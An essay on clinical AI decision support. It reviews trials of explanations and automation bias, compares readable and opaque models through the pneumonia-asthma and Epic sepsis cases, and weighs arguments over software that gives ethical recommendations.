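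That result appeared in all four experiments except the third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned there was a model. In the fourth experiment, some participants also got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among those who got it, showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had overloaded people with information, so that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

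But the researchers chose that apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue additional bathrooms. Seeing the weights helped people find faults in the model, even though it hindered those pricing a single apartment. A hospital could reasonably insist on seeing the weights before it buys a tool and still not display them at the bedside. Pricing apartments is very different from medicine, though, and a doctor who adds up MICAPS points every day might cope better than a member of the public using a model for the first time.

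### More recent trials

Explanations have not consistently improved clinicians' performance in newer studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from 2026, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a study can show an improvement simply because its tool was usually right. The review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Adding the heat map did not significantly improve their accuracy.

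*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (November 2025) had clinicians estimate gestational age alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence still rose, perhaps because they were doing the task for the third time.

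Written reasoning produced the most encouraging result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

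Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helped radiologists judge when its advice was wrong, but their figures for how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this. The ranges in the table depend on whether the model's explanation was correct.

| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists agreed when it was correct | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
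|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. They did not seem to check the reasoning closely, since they agreed with a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong and 91% of the time when it was right. Part of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. The reasoning still helped in a regression that controlled for the quality of the advice. It had no significant effect in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but limiting the analysis to those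 cases removed many in which advice could make a difference. Some of the agreement was probably coincidence, and the study cannot show how much because nobody recorded the radiologists' first answers.

Training doctors to be critical of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Every physician had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether those given flawed advice would have done better with none.

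*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. In it, 72 trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers had averaged from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like the message about the odd apartment, the traffic light drew attention to a suspicious case without explaining anything about the model. The trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could easily lead to worse decisions.

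These trials suggest that the format of an explanation matters a good deal, and that a warning about a particular case may be more useful than an account of how the model reached its answer. None of them overturns the older findings.

### What vignettes leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented or selected cases on a screen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have likewise used static written cases or structured tasks.

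One thing missing is workload. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. On a busy ward, a nurse may glance at an alarm's explanation for a few seconds, or not at all. Advice also takes time to use. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model listed the correct diagnosis among their top five far more often than students without one (91.2% against 47.1%), but they took 505 seconds per case instead of 287. A doctor who spends three and a half more minutes on every patient has to work longer or spend less time on other tasks.

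With repeated use, doctors may stop checking a tool that has made no visible mistakes for months, or start ignoring one that gives many false alarms. In experiments, often a third or a half of the advice is wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and people may be more alert when mistakes are that common. A wrong answer in a survey also harms nobody, so clinicians may be more careful with actual patients, though they may also be more reluctant to overrule a tool if they expect to be blamed.

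Evidence from real care is scarce and hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the paper takes this as evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. This is some reassurance against copying, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what they did when it was wrong.

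### A test to run before adoption

A hospital can learn how its staff respond to a tool by running a small trial on past cases with known answers. The most important step is to include some incorrect advice, because a trial with only correct advice cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested explanations only with correct advice. The errors should resemble mistakes the tool really makes, which the hospital can take from its validation results. Staff should know that the trial contains some errors but not where they are.

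The hospital then needs to assign clinicians at random to at least three groups: no tool, advice alone, and advice with an explanation. Without the advice-only group, it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. A fourth group could get scrambled explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* made these by shuffling which contribution went with which fact about the patient. If clinicians do as well with scrambled explanations as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. People scoring open-ended answers should not know which group each answer came from, as in *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the first Pakistani trial.

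Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the advice lets researchers calculate relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance. But the apartment experiments suggest that answering first may itself help people notice errors. A hospital that does not plan to require this step on the ward should therefore test some clinicians without it.

The number of wrong recommendations limits what the test can show. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

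*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgements of wrong advice. To detect a fall from 50% to 35%, that is about 170. If each clinician sees ten planted errors, 17 clinicians per group would be enough if all their judgements were independent. In practice the hospital might need twice as many, because a trusting doctor tends to be trusting every time.

Such a test includes a higher share of wrong recommendations than clinicians would see on the ward, so its raw score does not predict how they will perform there. Suppose clinicians accept 85% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice in a yes-or-no task with 20 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. They will decide about 68% of the cases correctly. If the tool is wrong in only 5 of 100 cases on the ward, the same acceptance rates give 82.5 correct decisions and about 3 harmful acceptances per 100 cases. The hospital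 should repeat this calculation with its own tool's error rate, and treat the result as optimistic if staff are likely to become less watchful over time.

Finally, the hospital should compare results by staff experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The advice was simulated to be right for the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40, so the study is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But an average over all staff could hide a difference this large between junior and senior readers. If the hospital finds one, it could have junior staff record their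 own reading before they see the advice, or ask a senior colleague to review the cases in which junior staff changed their minds.

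## Choosing between a readable model and a validated opaque one

If explanations don't help staff catch a tool's mistakes, a hospital can look for a readable model, which needs no separate explanation, or keep the opaque model and ask for proof that its output is reliable.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for choosing the readable model. She says a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

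Better explanations would still leave two practical problems. A clinician often has to adjust a score for something she knows that isn't in the record, but with an opaque model she can't tell whether the score already accounts for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and she suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. The second problem is data entry errors, which are more likely when a model has many inputs. If each of eCARTv5's 97 inputs independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, 62% of patients would have at least one wrong input.

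Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or lactate). When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data made a much bigger difference. Her general argument, based on the Rashomon effect, is that among many equally accurate models, at least one is probably simple. That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task.

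### What a clinician sees

A scoring system, such as MICAPS, gives whole numbers of points for a short list of facts. Rudin says that rounding the weights of a logistic regression, as the MICAPS team did, tends to lose accuracy, and she prefers to search for the best whole numbers directly. Her group's algorithm, RiskSLIM, minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero *b*ⱼ)

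where each *b*ⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if patient *i* had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part measures how badly the score fits the labels. λ is the price of including another factor, which gets in only if it improves the fit by more than that. The user sees a card of points and a table that converts the total into a risk. On Rudin's example card, which predicts rearrest, five yes-or-no facts each add or subtract one point, and a total of 2 means a risk of 73%.

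The card is easy to read, but the designers' choices still affect its trade-offs. If weights must be whole numbers up to 10, for instance, no factor on the card can count more than ten times as much as another.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each factor has its own curve *f*ⱼ, and the last sum covers a few pairs of factors that interact. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

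*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, trained on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. A clinician sees a graph for each factor and a heat map for each pair. The height of the graph is the amount that the factor adds to the log-odds of death. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 or more. Apart from any effect of the pairs, a very high fever therefore raises the score more than being 86 instead of 50. The software can also list one patient's terms in order of size. Unlike SHAP values, these are the numbers the model itself adds to get the score.

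Large additive models are harder to read. The same team built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest terms were the number of inpatient stays ever (40), in the past year (19), in the past six months (10) and in the past three months (4). Together they triple the odds of a return. But the four stays in the past three months are also included in the other three counts, so the way the model divides the effect among the terms is partly arbitrary, and a doctor should read them as a group.

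### The asthma case

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

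Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors considered them to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The label recorded who died after treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed treatment. A tool that followed the pattern could have sent people with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death.

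The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, the additive model showed the same asthma pattern in a graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to be protective, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. The heart-rate graph exposed a gap in the data, which contained no rates between 40 and 120 because the records coded normal or unmeasured rates as zero. A hospital that entered a real heart rate of 80 would be giving the model a value that never appeared in its training data.

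An expert can edit the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. But editing can't recover how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care, because the data include few asthma patients who went without it. Deleting the graph treats asthma as irrelevant, and redrawing it requires someone to choose how much risk asthma adds. If the team retrains the model without asthma as an input, the model may learn some of the same pattern from related factors such as wheezing.

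An ordinary validation study would probably have missed the problem. New asthma patients at the same hospitals would also have gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so the unedited model would have predicted their outcomes well. The safer, edited model might have looked slightly less accurate. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

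### The case for proof of reliability

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend. It describes the philosopher Alex London as the leading figure among those who put accuracy first. London argues that doctors know little about what causes many diseases or why many treatments work, and that they sensibly rely on careful testing instead. Others who share his view cite metformin, many antidepressants and gastric bypass surgery, which no one fully understands. London adds that choosing a less accurate tool because it is simpler can lead to avoidable illness and death.

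Medical history gives this view some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed it was wrong.

Blackman and Veerapen call this camp "reliabilist" because its members trust a method for its record of right answers. The 2023 editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises a similar argument by Pierce and colleagues, who hold that accuracy is enough to justify relying on a tool for a current patient. In their view, the best reason to want a causal explanation is to improve care for future patients.

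One objection to comparing models with drugs is that a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local equipment and habits. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who describes a network that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with training data and testing, and that explaining individual outputs would not solve it. They are right, but the reliabilist answer may then require a new test of the model at every hospital.

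The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood, but a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led her to choose it. With an opaque model, she may not know which facts produced the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. That helps her decide whether the tool suits the patient, but not whether this score depends on a blood sample she knows is spoiled.

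They also compare an unexplained AI diagnosis with an idiopathic one, in which doctors can name the illness but not its cause. Patients routinely consent to treatment after idiopathic diagnoses, so a missing explanation does not by itself make consent impossible. The argument is good for complex models but weaker for secret ones, because doctors don't know the cause of an idiopathic disease, whereas the maker of a secret model has the weights and chooses not to share them.

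London argues that the developers in the asthma case used the data to answer the wrong question. Given fuller information about treatment, he says, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He identifies the fault correctly, but there were probably too few untreated asthma patients for a model to learn this. Somebody also had to suspect the fault before anyone could fix it, and in this case people suspected it because of a rule they could read.

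### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Restricting developers to readable models can lead them to a more accurate model, because they have limited data and the restriction can stop them from fitting noise. Blackman and Veerapen argue that readability can never improve accuracy overall, since readable models are a subset of all possible models and the best of them can at most tie with the best model of any kind. This is true, but developers have no guarantee of finding the best model. The restriction seems to have helped in the pneumonia study, which reported the following areas under the curve.

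| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single factors | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate for pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees for readmission. Logistic regression was noticeably worse at predicting readmission, so a maker who compares an opaque model only with logistic regression may exaggerate how much accuracy a readable model sacrifices. The table shows that the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models can be negligible, but not how large it would be for a new tool. The results date from 2015, and both kinds of method have developed since. Caruana and colleagues were also testing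 their own approach.

With images, there is often no readable model to choose, because a single pixel has no clinical meaning and a scorecard that assigned points to pixels would be useless. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures and adds up the weighted similarities to produce its output. It might identify a sparrow by its head, throat and feathers. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist who sees two matching patches of lung may not know whether the match depends on texture, brightness or shape.

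Free text is somewhat easier because software can extract facts from notes and feed them into a readable model. The readmission model used summaries of doctors' notes as some of its inputs. If a language model does the extraction, that step is opaque, but staff can check each extracted fact against the original note.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic released a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a penalised logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it secret.

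Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

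Epic disputed the findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. He considers that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. A buyer given a developer's accuracy figure therefore also needs to know what the developer counted as a case. Results also varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external studies of this first version.

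The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotics as a predictor, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alarm that depends on the order may give them little new information. Anyone with the weights could have seen how much the score relied on antibiotics, which supports Rudin's view that readable models make faults easier to find.

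In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems that had made this adjustment. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The more complex model did better at every site, but Epic had also addressed problems with the old model's methods. The local adjustment may have helped too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from complexity. Epic could find out by training an additive model on the same data.

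The second version still needs careful local testing. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of the flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases there.

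The study doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives. Its sepsis label also depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt. That could make the model look more accurate than it is, although the researchers found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live.

Validation eventually exposed the first model's weaknesses and confirmed that the second was better, but it was slow. Hospitals used the first version for three years before the 2021 study, and the second had been out for about four years before its first multicentre test. The 2026 study cites a video meeting with two people from Epic as its source for the company's own validation results. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own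 patients. So "validated" may mean only that the developer tested the model, or that somebody tested it elsewhere.

### A procedure for choosing

A hospital should first consider what type of data the model uses. If the inputs are named facts in a table, the hospital can ask the maker how accurate the best readable model was on the same patients. Rudin proposes that the law should require makers of opaque models to report that comparison. She also considers a stricter rule that would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Even without either rule, a buyer can require the comparison in a contract. For scans and ECGs, there may be no readable model to compare, and the decision will depend mostly on validation.

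The next step is to count how many more patients with sepsis one model catches than the other at the threshold the hospital would use. Suppose 400 of 10,000 admissions involve sepsis, and the hospital sets each model to flag 1,500 patients. The opaque model catches 260 of the 400 and the readable one catches 252. If 28 patients were caught only by the opaque model and 20 only by the readable one, the difference of eight could easily be chance. The hospital should then choose the readable model, because the opaque one has not been shown to be more accurate and the readable one can be checked for faults. If the opaque model catches 320 instead, the hospital needs a strong reason to reject it.

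High stakes make both missed cases and hidden faults more harmful, so they are not enough to decide between the models. It is more useful to ask whether past outcomes can show what would happen if staff followed the tool. Past outcomes can show this reasonably well for an alarm that only prompts an extra examination, but they are a poor guide for a tool that decides who goes without treatment, as the asthma case shows. For such a tool, the hospital needs either a model that clinicians can inspect and correct or a trial that measures what happens to patients when staff use the tool.

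Some tools also trade one person's interests against another's, or one value against another. *"Just" accuracy?*, a 2022 paper on allocating scarce medical resources, argues that fair procedure requires explainability. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients can still understand and challenge the decision if a person makes it with the tool's help. But if that person doesn't know why the tool ranked a patient last, she can't explain that part of the decision. A hospital can reduce the problem by using the opaque model only to predict outcomes and setting the trade-off in a published rule. The hospital still has to test the model and rule together on invented patients, because predictions can also contain trade-offs, as the liver score's did. If a tool's output is itself a moral recommendation, no outcome could validate it.

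Whether it chooses a readable or an opaque model, the hospital needs an independent test on its own patients, ideally with the scores hidden from staff so that they can't affect treatment. Estimating a detection rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 92 sepsis cases. At the 3% rate in the four-system study, that means about 3,000 encounters, which could take a small hospital a year or more. A hospital that can't wait that long has another reason to prefer a readable model, because clinicians can check the weights for obvious faults before the model scores any patients.

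## Deciding whether an ethical recommendation has been justified

A hospital can check a sepsis alarm within days by seeing whether the patient develops sepsis, but it can't check advice to respect a patient's refusal of treatment this way. If a patient refuses a drug and dies, his death doesn't show that staff should have forced him to take it. They may have been right to respect his decision even if they expected him to die. If he changes his mind and recovers, that doesn't show they were right to wait. Outcomes matter, but somebody has to judge how much they matter compared with the patient's wishes. No later event can validate that judgement, so the hospital has to examine the reasons for it.

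### The argument from a refused medicine

Byrnes and Robinson think that no program of the kind now proposed can supply those reasons, even if its weights are open. Their main example comes from a case in which one of them was the ethicist. A 17-year-old had been HIV-positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. During a hospital stay for something minor, routine treatment became too much for him, and he began refusing the drugs. He was legally a minor, but had shown over years of treatment that he understood his situation. His refusal distressed the nurses, as did the thought of giving him the drugs by force.

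The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes give a distressed patient a life-saving drug by force, especially if a single dose is enough. But staff would have had to force treatment on this patient twice a day, indefinitely, and he could benefit in the long term only if he cooperated. After the discussion, the team understood how his case differed from cases where force would be right, and could explain this to his family and to colleagues.

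Suppose the nurses had consulted a program instead, and it had recommended respecting the refusal. The argument that this would not be enough has five steps:

1. Staff must be able to justify their decision to the family and to colleagues.
2. A course of action is right when the moral reasons for it outweigh the moral reasons against it.
3. To explain why it is right, staff therefore have to explain why the reasons for it outweigh the others.
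4. The program's weights, or the rule it applied, show only that they do.
5. Staff who have nothing except the program's output and its weights therefore cannot justify the decision.

Saying that "autonomy counted for more than health" only restates the recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson compare it with a football result: someone who asks why Team A beat Team B learns nothing from being told that Team A scored more points.

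The fourth step is the most doubtful, because some tools can explain a little of how they reached a recommendation. If the program had an input for how often staff would have to use force, the nurses could change it from "twice a day" to "once" and see whether the advice reversed. If it did, they would have found the difference that the ethicist pointed out, and could probably work out for themselves why it matters. But this works only if the developers thought to include that input, whereas the ethicist could notice the difference in conversation.

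Human explanations also stop at some point. If the family asked why a benefit that depends on cooperation isn't worth a daily struggle, the ethicist might have little to add except that most people would agree on reflection. Byrnes and Robinson do not say how far an explanation has to go. Their argument counts against a tool that gives only a list of weights, but less clearly against one that shows which facts would reverse its advice.

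They also say that even the programmers could not work out why the program arrived at its weights. METHAD's programmers could in one sense explain the weights, because the training procedure chose those that best reproduced ethicists' verdicts on textbook cases. But this only explains how the weights were produced, and it gives a family no reason to accept the decision. A tool could do better by showing the most similar textbook cases, along with any reasons their authors gave. Human ethicists do something like this when they compare a difficult case with one that has a clearer solution.

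### Asking a language model for the reasons

Another possible remedy is to have one program make the recommendation and a language model write the reasons. Meier, who helped build METHAD, compares it with ChatGPT and concludes that the ideal tool would combine a definite verdict with a verbal justification. METHAD gives only a number, while chatbots give arguments but often can't take a side because of their makers' content policies.

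Meier discusses a 2023 test in which Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and three co-authors gave ChatGPT the case of a woman in labour at 36 weeks. Her obstetrician thought she needed a caesarean because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she refused. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles and did not recommend either course. Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but made grave mistakes about non-maleficence and autonomy. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her for her own sake was ethically the same as overriding her for the baby's sake. Meier objects that a competent patient may refuse treatment when she alone will bear the consequences, but that protecting a baby who can't yet decide anything may sometimes justify overriding her.

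METHAD also had trouble with refusals by competent patients, but its developers had to compare its outputs with labels to discover the fault, whereas Meier could find ChatGPT's mistake by reading its argument. However, one case tested on a 2023 model is weak evidence about current models, and Meier cautions that one model's faults may not appear in its successors.

Byrnes and Robinson reject the combined approach. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to finish in time for a round of golf. He can't tell the patient that, so he searches Google for reasons that doctors prefer caesareans and gives her one of those. That reason may explain why some doctors recommend the operation, but it doesn't explain why he did. A language model that defended another program's advice would be doing much the same thing.

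The example shows that the written reasons would not explain the program's output. But the 17-year-old's family wants to know why the hospital will let him stop his treatment, not why the program produced its output. If a language model generates the reasons that force would be necessary twice a day and would fail without his cooperation, the nurses can check both claims and decide whether they are good reasons. If the nurses accept them, the reasons become their own. The obstetrician's answer is objectionable because he doesn't believe it and hasn't checked that it applies to his patient, whereas these nurses would believe their reasons and would have checked that they apply.

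More seriously, the language model could make a good case for either answer, as in the anticoagulant example. If the first program had advised force, the model could have written a persuasive paragraph about a deadly disease and a patient too young to understand the danger. No trial shows which of two moral arguments is stronger, so the nurses would do better to ask for the best case for each option before they see any recommendation. After comparing the two, they may not need the first program.

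### Whether human ethicists explain or rationalise

The golf example works only if the reasons honest ethicists state are the ones that moved them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give reasons to doubt this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors, even though most people in both groups try to be impartial. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each factor received, but the mental process behind those weights stays hidden. People also accept very poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if they added "because I have to make copies".

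Zerilli and colleagues conclude that software should normally meet the same standard as people facing similar stakes. It should give the kind of reasons people give each other, without having to expose its inner workings. They suggest that how the factors were weighed may be the most useful thing to tell someone affected by a decision, but Byrnes and Robinson don't consider this an explanation at all. They may disagree because their examples differ. Zerilli and colleagues discuss decisions such as those about parole and loans, where the weights can reveal that an improper factor counted. In the HIV case, everyone already knew that health and autonomy were the relevant considerations, and needed help weighing them.

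Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is at least familiar. People's hidden thought processes are fairly stable and similar, so others can anticipate how they go wrong. Opaque programs change quickly and differ in their data and goals, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. METHAD's early advice to transfuse a competent Jehovah's Witness who had refused supports Hill's argument, since few human ethicists would have given it.

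The evidence about human reasoning weakens the golf argument more than the football argument. The golf argument is the objection that a language model's reasons did not cause its recommendation, and the same is often true of people's reasons. The football argument doesn't depend on causes. A reason can be good or bad whether or not it motivated the person who gave it, so an ethicist who is rationalising still gives the team something to examine. Her reason also commits her in future cases. If she says force is wrong because staff would have to use it indefinitely, a colleague can ask what she would say about a patient who needs one injection.

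### Using a visible weighing to start a discussion

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that people often have strong moral intuitions without knowing their source. They think arguing with METHAD's weights could help a committee spell out its own reasoning. Where reasonable people differ, the tool could also show which weights favour continuing treatment and which favour stopping it.

For example, suppose a committee rates the strength of the 17-year-old's refusal at 0.9 out of 1 and the benefit of forcing him to take his drugs at 0.6, because the benefit depends on his cooperation. A simple weighted sum favours force only if the weight on benefit is more than 1.5 times the weight on refusal (0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5). If one dose were enough and the benefit rose to 0.9, the weight on benefit would only have to be larger than the weight on refusal. A member who favours force in the original case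 therefore knows that she has to defend a ratio above 1.5, and nobody has to believe that the tool's own weights are right.

*Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022), a commentary on METHAD, warns of anchoring, in which the first piece of evidence people see, however weak, influences what they decide later. Members should therefore write down their own view before they see the tool's number.

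Coin and Dubljević (*Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, 2022) point out that many inputs are subjective, so the advice may depend on who enters them. Meier and colleagues themselves note that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities, and they want patients to help answer such questions. A hospital could have two people enter the same case separately. If the tool's outputs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the two people disagree about the patient and should settle that before they discuss weights.

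Coin and Dubljević also think METHAD is biased towards treatment. It has no neutral range, so an output of exactly 0.5 counts as approval. They add that it overemphasises consequences, since it assesses good and bad outcomes separately but leaves out fairness. They would represent uncertainty explicitly and at first let software decide only cases where every moral consideration supports the same choice. But staff rarely need an ethicist for those cases. It would be more useful for METHAD to make no recommendation when its output is close to 0.5. If this neutral range extended 0.23 on each side, which is the program's average test error, it would run from 0.27 to 0.73 and would probably include many hard cases.

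Rahimzadeh and colleagues go further and call it unethical to leave out justice, because inequality affects the other considerations too. For instance, a patient may refuse a treatment because he can't afford to miss work. A form that records only his preference would make his refusal look like an exercise of autonomy, when the hospital might be able to remove the obstacle.

### Advice that staff may ignore or must follow

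A committee that finds the weights useful must still decide how much authority to give the tool's recommendations. Byrnes and Robinson present this as a dilemma. If staff are free to ignore the advice, they will probably follow it only when it matches what they were already inclined to do. They asked because they were unsure, and a recommendation without reasons leaves them just as unsure. If they must follow it, a typing error or a gap in the training cases could lead them to force drugs on the 17-year-old twice a day, and no one on the team would have the authority to stop it. The hospital could employ an ethicist to check each recommendation, but the software's main attraction was that it would save the cost of one.

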